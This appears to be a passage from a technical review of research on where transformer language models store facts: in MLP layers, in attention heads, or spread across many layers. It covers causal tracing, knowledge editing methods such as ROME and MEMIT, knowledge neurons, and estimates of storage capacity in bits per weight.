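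Both editing methods change only the matrix that newer models call $W_{\mathrm{down}}$. Zhu and colleagues froze this matrix when they trained the gate and up matrices, and they found little forgetting. But training those matrices changes the keys, so it could still make a model lose access to facts stored in $W_{\mathrm{down}}$.

### From the subject to the answer in three steps

If MLP layers look up facts at the subject's last token, the model still has to get the right one to the end of the sentence. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J do this, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that each model completed correctly. In "Beats Music is owned by", for which the answer is "Apple", their account has three steps:

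1. Early MLP layers add many attributes of Beats Music to the vector at the subject's last token.
2. Attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention in the upper layers uses the relation to pick out "Apple" from the subject's vector and bring it to the last token.

To test the first step, the researchers converted the subject's vector into word scores and took the top 50 words. For Iron Man, one such list included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. This share rose through the layers to almost half. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in ten consecutive early layers cut the share by about 88%. Doing the same with attention cut it by less than 30%.

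This is some of the strongest evidence that MLP layers store facts, because it compares them with attention in the same experiment. But the measure counts related words, whether or not the vector contains the particular fact in the prompt. Switching off ten MLP layers might also disrupt much more than facts. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) partly addresses this concern by comparing the effect on factual tokens with that on function words. MLP layers contributed more than attention to factual tokens, and the gap between factual tokens and function words was also wider for MLP layers.

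To test the second and third steps, the researchers stopped the last token from attending to other parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject.

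The researchers then checked which layers brought the answer to the last token. They counted a layer if its output at that token scored the answer above every other word. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer did this for 68.2% of prompts, and at least one MLP layer did for 31.3%.

When attention extracted the right word, that word often didn't stand out in the subject's own vector, where its average rank was only about 1,000. In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers found an attention head whose value and output weights linked the subject to the answer. So in the three-step account, MLP layers do not store all the facts, and attention does more than move them. *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey by Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), still lists storage in MLP layers and storage in attention as competing hypotheses.

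### Does the pattern hold in newer models?

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated causal tracing on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and on two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Masked diffusion models start with a row of blanks, fill them in over several steps, and can use text on both sides of each blank.

All four models had the same main site, the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. In an ordinary language model, the full name isn't available until that token, which might be the only reason the site is there. In a diffusion model, the full name is available at every token, yet the site was the same, though weaker and more spread out. Dream also isn't an independent case, because its developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5.

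Park and Jo also inserted 500 facts at once with a version of MEMIT. Edits to the diffusion models worked best at the subject's last token and in early-to-middle layers, with success rates of 82% to 86% in LLaDA and 93% to 95% in Dream. Edits often failed when the new answer was several tokens long, because the method had prepared the model only for a completely blank answer, not a partly filled one. Including partly filled answers in the search for the new output fixed much of the problem.

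Image-and-text models don't always use early MLP layers to recall facts. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that the language models inside three LLaVA models use these layers to recall facts about a named entity, but the full LLaVA models don't use them in the same way when the entity appears in a picture. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B recall facts in a similar way from names and pictures. A model can therefore have facts in its MLP layers that it recalls from a name but not from an image.

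Several studies suggest that no single layer holds a fact. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to recall a given fact. One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

They first find the layer after which the subject needs no further processing, by copying the subject's vector from that layer into all the later ones and checking that the answer stays the same. They then pass the vector through only some of the earlier layers. In the skipped layers, they insert vectors from the same sentence about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". If the model still outputs "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary. They choose the longest skip that preserves the answer, then repeat the search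 from where it ends.

Hochman and colleagues found that most facts needed several layers, often not adjacent. Most also had at least one backup route through a different, deeper set of layers. These backup routes weaken conclusions from ablation, because a model may still answer correctly after researchers switch off a layer it normally uses. Hochman and colleagues suggest that edits may succeed by changing a necessary step in recall, wherever the fact is stored. Their method tests whole layers, with attention and MLP together, so it can't show how much each contributes.

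*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) tested mixture-of-experts models, whose alternative MLPs are called experts. In a Qwen3 model, restoring one expert in layer 44 helped recall more than restoring a comparable expert did. In Mixtral, restoring the expert selected for testing showed no such advantage; only restoring the full set of experts used for the token did. How narrowly researchers can locate a fact seems to depend on the model.

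The newer studies also find a larger role for attention. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLP layers matter most in GPT-type models, but found that recall in Qwen-based models depends more on attention. Park and Jo found an extra contribution from early attention in Qwen2.5 and Dream, though the MLP site was still the main one. The disagreement may come from differences in the models or interventions.

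In LLaDA, the measured effect of the MLP layers depends heavily on how many layers are restored at once. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restored ten neighboring layers at a time and found that MLP layers accounted for most of the effect. When the researchers restored one layer at a time, no MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03, while the first attention layer had an effect of about 0.23. Their explanation is that the early MLP layers retrieve the fact together, using information that the first attention layer has written into the subject's vector. Attention-only tuning can change that information.

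## What is the evidence against storage in the MLP layers alone?

The idea that MLP layers store a model's facts can mean three different things:

- MLP layers hold most of the facts.
- MLP layers hold all of the facts.
- Each fact has one location, such as a single layer or a few neurons.

The strongest evidence is against each fact being stored in a single location. Certain attention heads also seem to link subjects to answers in their own weights, which is some evidence that MLP layers don't hold all the facts. Little of the evidence counts against MLP layers holding most facts.

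Attention-only tuning freezes every MLP layer, so what matters for this method is how much factual knowledge is stored outside them, not how many MLP layers hold a given fact.

### Does tracing show which layer to edit?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to help choose which layers to edit, but they compared tracing and editing results using averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the results agree for individual facts. If a fact is stored in the layer where tracing locates it, editing that layer should work best.

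They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each one, they used ROME to insert a false answer at nine different layers, one layer at a time. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\text{edit score} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{after}}(\text{false}) - p_{\mathrm{before}}(\text{false})}{1 - p_{\mathrm{before}}(\text{false})}$$

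They measured the tracing effect at the same layer by restoring the MLP outputs of five neighboring layers:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{restored}}(\text{true}) - p_{\mathrm{corrupted}}(\text{true})}{p_{\mathrm{clean}}(\text{true}) - p_{\mathrm{corrupted}}(\text{true})}$$

This is the indirect effect defined earlier, taken as a share of the drop that the noise caused.

The researchers then used linear regression to predict the edit scores. They judged each regression by

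$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the score of edit $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the predicted score and $\bar y$ is the average. An $R^2$ of 1 means that the predictions are perfect, and 0 means that they are no better than always guessing the average.

| Used to predict the edit score | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Which layer the edit changed | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
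| Both | 0.948 |

The choice of layer explained nearly all the variation in how well edits worked, and the tracing effect explained almost none beyond that. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits even worked slightly less well for facts with a larger tracing effect (correlation of −0.13).

These figures may slightly understate tracing's value, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the model had to learn to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's vectors,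 a task that closely resembles tracing itself.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing shows which internal states carry information about a fact while the model processes a sentence, whereas editing shows where a change in the weights can alter the answer. An edit at one layer may override what other layers supply, an idea they summarize as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

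This result makes ROME and MEMIT weaker evidence about where the original facts were stored, though tracing still seems a good guide to which token to edit. The result doesn't show that attention stores facts, because the researchers traced and edited only MLP layers. They also used only short English prompts and two older models.

### Do "knowledge neurons" hold knowledge?

Dai and colleagues found small groups of MLP neurons that affect the answer to a particular factual prompt. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. They looked for the neurons that make BERT write "those horses" rather than "that horses", using 283 determiner-noun pairs, each in 1,000 different sentences.

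The search found the same neuron for every pair with "these" or "those", but never for pairs with "this" or "that". It found another neuron for most of the singular pairs. Setting the first neuron to zero made words such as "two", "both" and "several" less likely and most singular words more likely, although the search hadn't included any of these words.

The word "scattered" also became less likely. It can describe something singular, as in "scattered rioting", but it appears more often with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. They argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

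The grammar neurons were in the same upper layers as the fact neurons, and the search located them about as precisely, so finding a few important neurons is not unique to facts. But MLP layers could easily store both grammar and facts. The link between "Ireland" and "Dublin" may be only a pattern of words, but a model that loses it will still get the question wrong, so whether we call the link knowledge makes little difference to the study of forgetting.

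A more serious objection is that the effects are small. Editing the number neurons changed BERT's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases. Niu and colleagues also cite tests by Yao and colleagues (2023), in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended new fact in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on model and dataset. If a few neurons held a whole fact, changing them should change the answer more reliably. Much of the information must be elsewhere, though it could be in other MLP neurons.

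Causal tracing results were also less consistent than Meng and colleagues had described. In their account, MLP layers in the middle of the network recall the fact, and attention later copies it to the output. Niu and colleagues didn't find this division of roles when they traced grammar, or for many individual facts.

### Neurons that change with the wording

Dai and colleagues kept only the neurons that recurred across most wordings of a fact, which assumes that each fact has a stable set of neurons. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) reports that this assumption fails for many facts, and proposes that the neurons correspond to a particular query rather than to the underlying fact.

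This is further evidence against a fact having one small location, but it has another possible explanation. The search finds any neuron that affects the answer, including neurons that help process the wording. If two wordings lead to the same stored link by different routes, the search would find different neurons for each.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) defends a narrower kind of localization, looking for neurons tied to an entity, such as a person, rather than to one fact about that entity. In one experiment, using several of the best-ranked neurons was only marginally better than using the single best one.

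The strongest evidence comes from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and one set of questions. The researchers used only two prompts per entity to find and check the neurons. They also chose the strength of one intervention separately for each entity, which may make the results look better than they would with a fixed strength. Even if the finding is correct, a neuron that identifies the Space Needle could pass the landmark's identity to later layers, which then supply "Seattle", rather than store the location itself.

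### Why don't edits carry over to related facts?

ROME's edits usually still work after a simple rewording of the prompt. Niu and colleagues tried two harder tests, in which they reversed the fact or replaced a word with a synonym. The table shows examples from GPT-2 XL.

| Edit | Prompt that the edit changed | Related prompt that it didn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's capital becomes Rome | "The capital of Canada is" now leads to "Rome" | "Ottawa is the capital of" still leads to "Canada" |
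| A lawyer treats toothache | "To treat my toothache, I should see a" now leads to "lawyer" | The same prompt with "tooth pain" still leads to "dentist" |

In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, between 96% and 100% of edits worked on the original prompt, but far fewer passed the harder tests.

Edits also often fail to change facts that follow from the new one. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model's answer for the city where he studied should change from Dublin to Boston. Niu and colleagues cite a success rate of about 50% on such questions and about 90% on rewordings of the edited fact. In *PMET*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) present an editing method based on MEMIT and acknowledge that models edited with either method can't reason from the new fact.

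The failure to reverse a fact is the easiest to explain. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) discuss the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". They suggest that models store facts as one-way links, so learning one direction does little to teach the other. An edited fact that works in only one direction may therefore resemble the facts models learn in ordinary training. The Canada example has a further problem, because "Rome is the capital of Italy" is still a reasonable sentence after the edit.

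The synonym failure is more revealing. ROME computes its key from the activations at the subject's last token, so "toothache" and "tooth pain" probably give different keys. Either the model links each phrase to "dentist" separately, or the phrases come to share a meaning only after the edited layer.

These results count more strongly against a single location if a fact includes every wording, both directions and the obvious consequences, because no edit to one layer seems to reach all of these. The failures are compatible with one location if a fact is just a link from one subject to one answer. Under either definition, they are not evidence for storage in attention, because the other links could be in other MLP layers.

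### Do attention heads store answers?

In their 2023 study of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found heads whose own weights linked the subject to the answer in about a third of the cases in which attention extracted it. To look for such links, they calculated, for every pair of tokens,

$$G = E\,W_V W_O\,E^{\top}$$

where $E$ holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's slices of those matrices. The entry in row $s$ and column $a$ estimates how much the head raises the score of $a$ when it reads $s$. They counted a link if the answer was among the ten highest entries for any of the subject's tokens.

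In GPT-2 XL, the links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45 of 48. The heads used most often each held hundreds of links.

This is the most direct evidence against MLP layers holding all the facts, but it relies on an approximation. The formula uses each token's original vector, while a head in an upper layer reads a vector that many earlier layers have changed. A link in $G$ may therefore not reflect what the head does in practice.

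The attention layers also relied on earlier layers. When the researchers gave the attention layers an early version of the subject's vector, those layers extracted the answer up to 50% less often. The early MLP layers were the main source of the information added to the subject's vector, so a fact may depend on links in both the MLP and attention layers.

Some associations are already present in the original vectors of the subject's tokens, before any attention or MLP layer. Geva and colleagues also measured the share of subject-related words in these vectors. For the token with the highest share, the average was 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J, compared with almost half later in the network. Some of this may reflect simple resemblance between words, such as "Roman" and "Rome".

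### How several components add up to one answer

Chughtai and colleagues examined what each head contributes, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. Their prompts were short, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Leaving aside the final normalisation, a head at the last token $N$ changes the score of word $t$ by

$$\sum_j A_{Nj}\,\big(x_j W_V W_O\big)\cdot w_t$$

where $A_{Nj}$ is the attention that the last token pays to token $j$, $x_j$ is that token's normalised vector, and $w_t$ is the word's row in the output embedding. The sum has one term for each token, so the researchers could separate what a head takes from the subject ("The Colosseum") from what it takes from the relation ("is in the country of").

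They found three kinds of head:

- Subject heads take at least ten times as much from the subject as from the relation. They add facts about the subject whether or not the prompt asks for them. One adds "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for a country.
- Relation heads do the opposite. They raise many possible answers of the right type, such as the names of countries, and pay little regard to the subject.
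- Mixed heads take a substantial amount from both.

The MLP layers at the last token also raised many answers of the right type, without favoring the correct one.

No single component has to pick out the answer. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Spain". If these are the only three words and their scores start at zero, softmax gives these probabilities:

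| Active heads | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads only | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Relation heads only | 47% | 6% | 47% |
| Both | 79% | 11% | 11% |

Neither group can decide between its two favorites, but together they clearly prefer "Italy".

This is good evidence that recall happens in more than one place, but weaker evidence that attention stores facts about particular subjects. Early MLP layers may already have written "plays basketball" into Jordan's vector in some internal form, which the subject head then converts into the word. In that case, the MLP layers store the link between Jordan and basketball, and the head stores only the mapping from the internal form to the word. The relation heads seem to store general knowledge about types of answer, such as which words are countries.

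Even if a subject head only translates, fine-tuning its $W_V$ or $W_O$ could stop the model from producing "basketball" while every MLP weight stays frozen.

Chughtai and colleagues wrote their small dataset by hand and kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten. They also studied the MLP layers only at the prompt's last token, so their results don't conflict with the evidence that earlier MLP layers add facts at the subject's last token.

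According to Jia and colleagues, Yao and colleagues (2024) removed connections between model components to find "knowledge circuits", groups of components that work together to express a fact. Hochman and colleagues' finding that most facts need several layers, often with a backup route, broadly supports this. But a circuit includes everything that recall needs, so an attention head that only moves information is part of the circuit even if it stores nothing.

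### Heads that only seem to recall facts

Some heads make correct answers more likely without supplying any facts. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B on prompts that contradict what the models have learned, such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". A few heads, which an earlier study had called factual recall heads, make the true answer more likely relative to the one in the prompt. Increasing these heads' attention to the false answer makes the models give the true one more often, up to a point.

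When Campregher and colleagues tried prompts that stated the correct fact, strengthening the same heads could suppress the correct answer. They conclude that the heads discourage copying from the prompt in general. "English" gains in the Australian example because the heads lower the score of "Indonesian", not because they store a link between Australia and English.

This doesn't account for the heads that Geva's and Chughtai's groups found, because their prompts contained no answer to copy. But it shows that a head doesn't necessarily store facts just because it raises the share of correct answers.

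### Does it help to edit attention as well?

Li and colleagues ran 1,209 factual prompts through GPT-J and measured how similar each attention and MLP layer's output was to its input at the last token. After layer 15, the similarity gradually settled for the MLP layers but kept changing for the attention layers. They infer that attention mostly stores general patterns for extracting knowledge, along with "a small amount of factual knowledge", and advise against changing attention weights when adding facts.

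That inference is loose, because the similarity between a layer's input and output doesn't show what its weights store. The editing experiment is more useful. PMET searches for changes to the attention output and the MLP output that together produce the new answer, then writes only the MLP change into the weights. The researchers compared this with a version that also wrote the attention change into $W_O$. The table gives the results on GPT-J, in percent, using the same measures as for ROME and MEMIT.

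| Facts inserted | Rewording: MLP only | Rewording: MLP and attention | Specificity: MLP only | Specificity: MLP and attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96.1 | 96.8 | 80.1 | 78.9 |
| 5,623 | 94.5 | 96.0 | 74.2 | 70.8 |
| 10,000 | 92.8 | 93.5 | 71.4 | 68.6 |

Changing attention as well made the new facts slightly more robust to rewording, but did more damage to the model's answers about similar subjects. Li and colleagues suggest that the change helps the model extract facts like the new ones and makes it worse at extracting others. Attention-only tuning also trains $W_O$, so it could carry the same risk, although fine-tuning changes the matrix differently.

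The comparison supports writing new facts into the MLP layers, but it doesn't include a test of changing attention alone. PMET also follows MEMIT's procedure, so it presumably edits the same early-to-middle layers. Geva and colleagues found most of their fact-carrying heads in the upper layers, which this experiment probably left unchanged. Hase and colleagues also showed that the best place to write a new fact can differ from where the old one was stored.

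### Do MLP layers still hold most of the facts?

The main evidence against storage in the MLP layers alone comes from *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, which tested 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The researchers ran three experiments, using 100 facts that the model being tested could complete correctly.

In one experiment, researchers added noise to the subject and then restored one component's output. Restoring early MLP layers had the largest effects in GPT and Llama models. In the Qwen2.5 models and the DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention layers also had large effects, sometimes larger than those of the MLP layers.

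In the second, they repeated Meng and colleagues' severing test, which restores a state while holding one component's output at its corrupted value. The table shows how much of the benefit of restoration was lost when they severed each component in the layers where its effect was most concentrated.

| Model | Lost when MLP layers were severed | Lost when attention was severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.5% | 31.3% |
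| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 83.6% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.6% | −0.1% |

Severing the MLP layers did far more harm than severing the attention layers in all four models, including the two in which attention had seemed very important. The researchers argue that severing understates attention's role, because when one attention layer is blocked, information can reach its destination through others.

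Their third experiment therefore used a version of Geva and colleagues' blocking test. They switched off either attention or the MLPs in five consecutive layers at the subject's last token, then measured the share of subject-related words. Blocking attention in early layers greatly reduced that share in most Qwen models. They conclude that these models store a substantial part of their factual associations in early attention.

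Blocking or restoring early attention could affect recall even if attention stored no facts. Early attention brings the earlier parts of a name to its last token. If researchers block it, the MLP layers at "Needle" may never receive "Space", so they can't look up the landmark. Restoring it after adding noise would give the MLP layers the full name again.

The models also don't divide neatly by family. Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention in the blocking experiment, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave inconsistent results. The researchers don't know why the models differ, but suggest that how a model splits names into tokens may be one reason.

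All 17 models are dense, so each layer has a single MLP that every token passes through. The earlier mixture-of-experts results, for a Qwen3 model and Mixtral, differ on how narrowly researchers can locate a fact. They compare experts with one another, so they don't show how much attention contributes.

Severing, like the earlier blocking experiment by Geva and colleagues, suggests that recall depends more on MLP layers than on attention. This fits the claim that MLP layers hold most facts but doesn't prove it, because a component can be essential for recall without storing the fact. A useful next test would compare subjects with single-token names to subjects whose names span several tokens. With a single-token name, attention has no earlier name tokens to draw on. If blocking early attention at that token still removed the facts, the result would be much harder to explain unless attention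 stored some of them.

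## How many facts can attention and MLP weights hold?

Small transformers trained on made-up facts can store about 2 bits of information per weight, and models with no MLP layers reach about the same figure if trained long enough. Researchers can measure this because they generate the facts and train each model from scratch, so they know exactly how much information there is to store. If ordinary models store facts at the same density, their MLP layers hold most of the facts simply because they have most of the weights.

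### Counting the bits in invented biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. They gave each person one of 2 pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects of study and 263 employers, all chosen at random. Multiplying these numbers gives $S_0 \approx 2.1\times 10^{14}$ possible combinations.

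Picking out one combination takes $\log_2 S_0 \approx 47.6$ bits, or about 48 yes-or-no questions. The model must also learn which names exist, out of $N_0$ = 160 million possible ones. For $N$ people and a model with $P$ weights, the number of bits stored per weight is

$$R = \frac{N\log_2\!\big(N_0/e^{p_1}\big) + N\log_2\!\big(S_0/e^{p_2}\big)}{P}$$

Here $p_1$ is the model's average loss, in nats, on a person's name, and $p_2$ is its loss on the attributes. Neither includes the loss on the surrounding wording. A model that splits its probability evenly between the correct birth city and a wrong one loses one bit for that person, and a model that guesses the attributes at random is counted as storing zero bits about them. A model that has learned 100,000 people perfectly holds about 10.6 bits for each name and 47.6 bits for each person's attributes, or 5.8 million bits in total. At 2 bits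 per weight, that takes 2.9 million weights.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million weights. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models at every size stored at least 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 appearances, capacity fell to about 1 bit per weight. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each had almost no effect on capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits more than halved it.

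According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Morris and colleagues used a different method and estimated about 3.6 bits per weight for the same type of model, which suggests a range of 2 to 4 bits.

### Models with small MLP layers, or none

A standard GPT-2 block of width $d$ has $4d^2$ attention weights and $8d^2$ MLP weights. Allen-Zhu and Li then cut the MLP layers to a quarter of their size in one version and removed them completely in another. They also tested Llama-style models, which use gated MLP layers. The table shows approximate bits per weight.

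| Model | 1,000 appearances | 100 appearances |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 | 2 | 1 |
| MLP layers cut to a quarter | 2 | 1 |
| No MLP layers | 2 | lower by a factor of more than 1.5 |
| Llama-style | 2 | lower by a factor of up to 1.3 |

These figures are per weight, so a model without MLP layers still holds only about a third as much information as a standard model of the same width and depth. It must store nearly all of that information in attention. The biographies use only 3,275 different tokens, so in a 12-layer model as wide as the smallest GPT-2, the embedding table would make up about 8% of the weights left without the MLP layers.

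Removing the MLP layers shows what attention can store without them, but not what it stores when they are present. The version with smaller MLP layers is better evidence for that. If its attention layers held no facts, its $2d^2$ MLP weights would have to hold about 6 bits each, far above any figure that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. Under the same assumption, the standard model's MLP weights would need to hold only 3 bits each, which is less implausible given the estimate of 3.6.

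Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models probably don't store knowledge only in MLP layers. But when each fact appeared only 100 times in training, models without MLP layers did clearly worse, even with the best of three learning rates. MLP layers therefore seem to help a model learn facts faster, even if attention can eventually store as much per weight.

### How one matrix stores many pairs

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, explain why both kinds of layer can store facts. An associative memory is a matrix that returns a stored output when it receives the matching input. If input $x$ has the vector $e_x$ and its answer $f(x)$ has the vector $u_{f(x)}$, the matrix is a sum of outer products, one for each pair:

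$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,e_x^{\top}$$

Reading out an answer means multiplying $W$ by the input's vector and picking the answer whose vector has the largest dot product with the result. ROME's edit to an MLP matrix is also a single outer product, added to the existing weights.

Here is an example with three countries and vectors of only two entries:

| Country | Input vector | Capital | Output vector |
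|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0) | Paris | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Japan | (−0.5, 0.87) | Tokyo | (1, 0) |
| Egypt | (−0.5, −0.87) | Cairo | (−0.5, −0.87) |

Adding the three outer products gives

$$W \approx \begin{pmatrix}-0.75 & 1.30\\ 1.30 & 0.75\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.75\\1.30\end{pmatrix}$$

For France, the score is 1.5 for Paris and −0.75 for each of the other capitals. The matrix also gives the right answers for Japan and Egypt. It stores three facts even though only two directions can be at right angles in two dimensions.

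The number of facts can grow much faster than the number of dimensions. The score of a wrong answer $y$ includes interference from every stored pair:

$$u_y^{\top}We_x = \sum_{x'} \big(u_y^{\top}u_{f(x')}\big)\big(e_{x'}^{\top}e_x\big)$$

Two random unit vectors with $d$ entries have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt d$, so most terms in the sum are about $1/d$ in size, with random signs. Adding $N$ of them gives roughly $\sqrt N/d$, while the right answer scores about 1. So, up to logarithmic factors, the matrix works until $N$ approaches $d^2$, which is its number of weights.

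An attention head's value and output matrices multiply to form a matrix of limited rank. Nichani and colleagues prove that a matrix of rank $m$ can store about $md$ pairs, and that an MLP layer with $m$ inner units can also store about $md$. In both cases, capacity is roughly proportional to the number of weights. The proofs leave out constant factors, so they don't show that an attention weight and an MLP weight hold exactly the same amount.

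### Trading attention weights for MLP weights

Nichani and colleagues also built a recall task in which a prompt hides one subject and one relation among meaningless tokens. The answer depends on both. They prove that a transformer with one layer can solve the task in either of two ways:

- Attention stores the facts. One head recognises the subject and raises every answer that goes with it, while another recognises the relation and raises every answer of that type. Only the right answer gets both increases.
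- The MLP layer stores the facts. Attention finds the subject and the relation and adds their vectors together, and the MLP layer maps each such sum to its answer.

The first way closely resembles the subject heads and relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8B. In both constructions, the query and key matrices only select tokens. When attention stores the facts, they are in $W_V$ and $W_O$.

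The researchers trained models of many shapes on the task. The largest number of facts a model could learn grew in proportion to its total number of weights, whichever layer those weights were in. With 32 subjects and 32 relations, or 1,024 facts, models with fewer MLP weights could still answer almost perfectly if they had more attention weights. MLP weights can replace attention weights only up to a point, because only attention can find the subject and relation, and it needs enough weights to do so.

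### Writing facts into an MLP layer

Researchers can also calculate an MLP layer's weights directly from a list of facts. To judge how efficient such a layer is, they compare it with the smallest number of weights that could possibly work. $F$ facts with $M$ possible answers each can form $M^F$ different lists, and $P$ weights of $b$ bits have only $2^{bP}$ possible settings. There must be at least one setting for each list, so

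$$2^{bP} \ge M^F, \qquad P \ge \frac{F\log_2 M}{b}$$

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, do this in three steps:

1. They give each answer a short code, a vector whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers.
2. They choose the gate matrix at random, then solve a set of linear equations for the up matrix, so that the layer turns each input into the code for its answer.
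3. They multiply the code by a matrix that expands it to full width and gives the right answer the highest score.

For suitable answer vectors, the number of weights grows at the same rate as the lower bound. The layers needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than those built by Nichani and colleagues' method, but about 20 times more than layers trained in the ordinary way.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a simpler formula. "Hebbian" refers to the outer-product rule for storing pairs. With $k_i$ as the input vector of fact $i$ and $v_i$ as the vector of its answer, they set

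$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = B\,\psi(x), \qquad \psi(x) = (Ax)\odot(Gx), \qquad B = \sum_i v_i\,\psi(k_i)^{\top}$$

$A$ and $G$, which correspond to the up and gate matrices, are random. Only $B$, which corresponds to $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, depends on the facts. With suitable scaling, $\psi(k)^{\top}\psi(x)$ equals $(k^{\top}x)^2$ on average. Two inputs with a dot product of 0.1 therefore interfere by only about 0.01, so the layer can hold more facts than a plain $d \times d$ matrix.

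The margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong score. For random inputs and answers, Garcia and colleagues prove that the smallest margin over all the facts is at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

where $m$ is the number of inner units, $d$ is the width and $C$ is a constant. To keep it above zero, $md$ has to grow in proportion to $F\log F$, the same rate as the lower bound. A refined version that fits $A$ and $G$ to the facts needs 6 to 10 times as many weights as ordinary training. Trained layers must therefore do something more efficient, and the formula is not a full account of how they store facts.

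The growth rate also held when Garcia and colleagues used vectors recorded inside Qwen3-0.6B. The "facts" in this test were pairs of inputs and outputs from one of the model's MLP layers, sampled as it processed ordinary text. The test shows that the growth rate holds for realistic vectors, but not that Qwen stores its facts this way.

### Training attention around a frozen MLP layer

Both groups inserted an MLP layer holding a known set of facts into a one-layer transformer, froze that layer and trained attention to use it. The model had to find one input token among junk tokens and give its answer at the end. This setup is close to attention-only tuning, except that the MLP layer's contents are known exactly.

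A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the MLP layer, because attention might have memorised the fact itself. After training, Dugan and colleagues therefore replaced the MLP layer with one that held different facts, and checked whether the model gave the new answers. To get above 99% on this test, they had to make four changes to the transformer:

- use the same token vectors for the transformer and the MLP layer
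- remove the connections that carry information around each layer
- freeze the normalisation step before the MLP layer
- fix $W_V$ and $W_O$ so that attention passes on vectors unchanged

The last change leaves attention almost no room to store facts, because attention can then choose only which tokens to read. When Garcia and colleagues tested their models only on the facts used in training, without replacing the MLP layer, the models stored 2 to 8 times more facts at the same MLP size. They infer that attention was helping to store the facts. This test required 99% accuracy instead of 100%, which may account for some of the gap. Still, freezing an MLP layer evidently doesn't force a model to rely on it.

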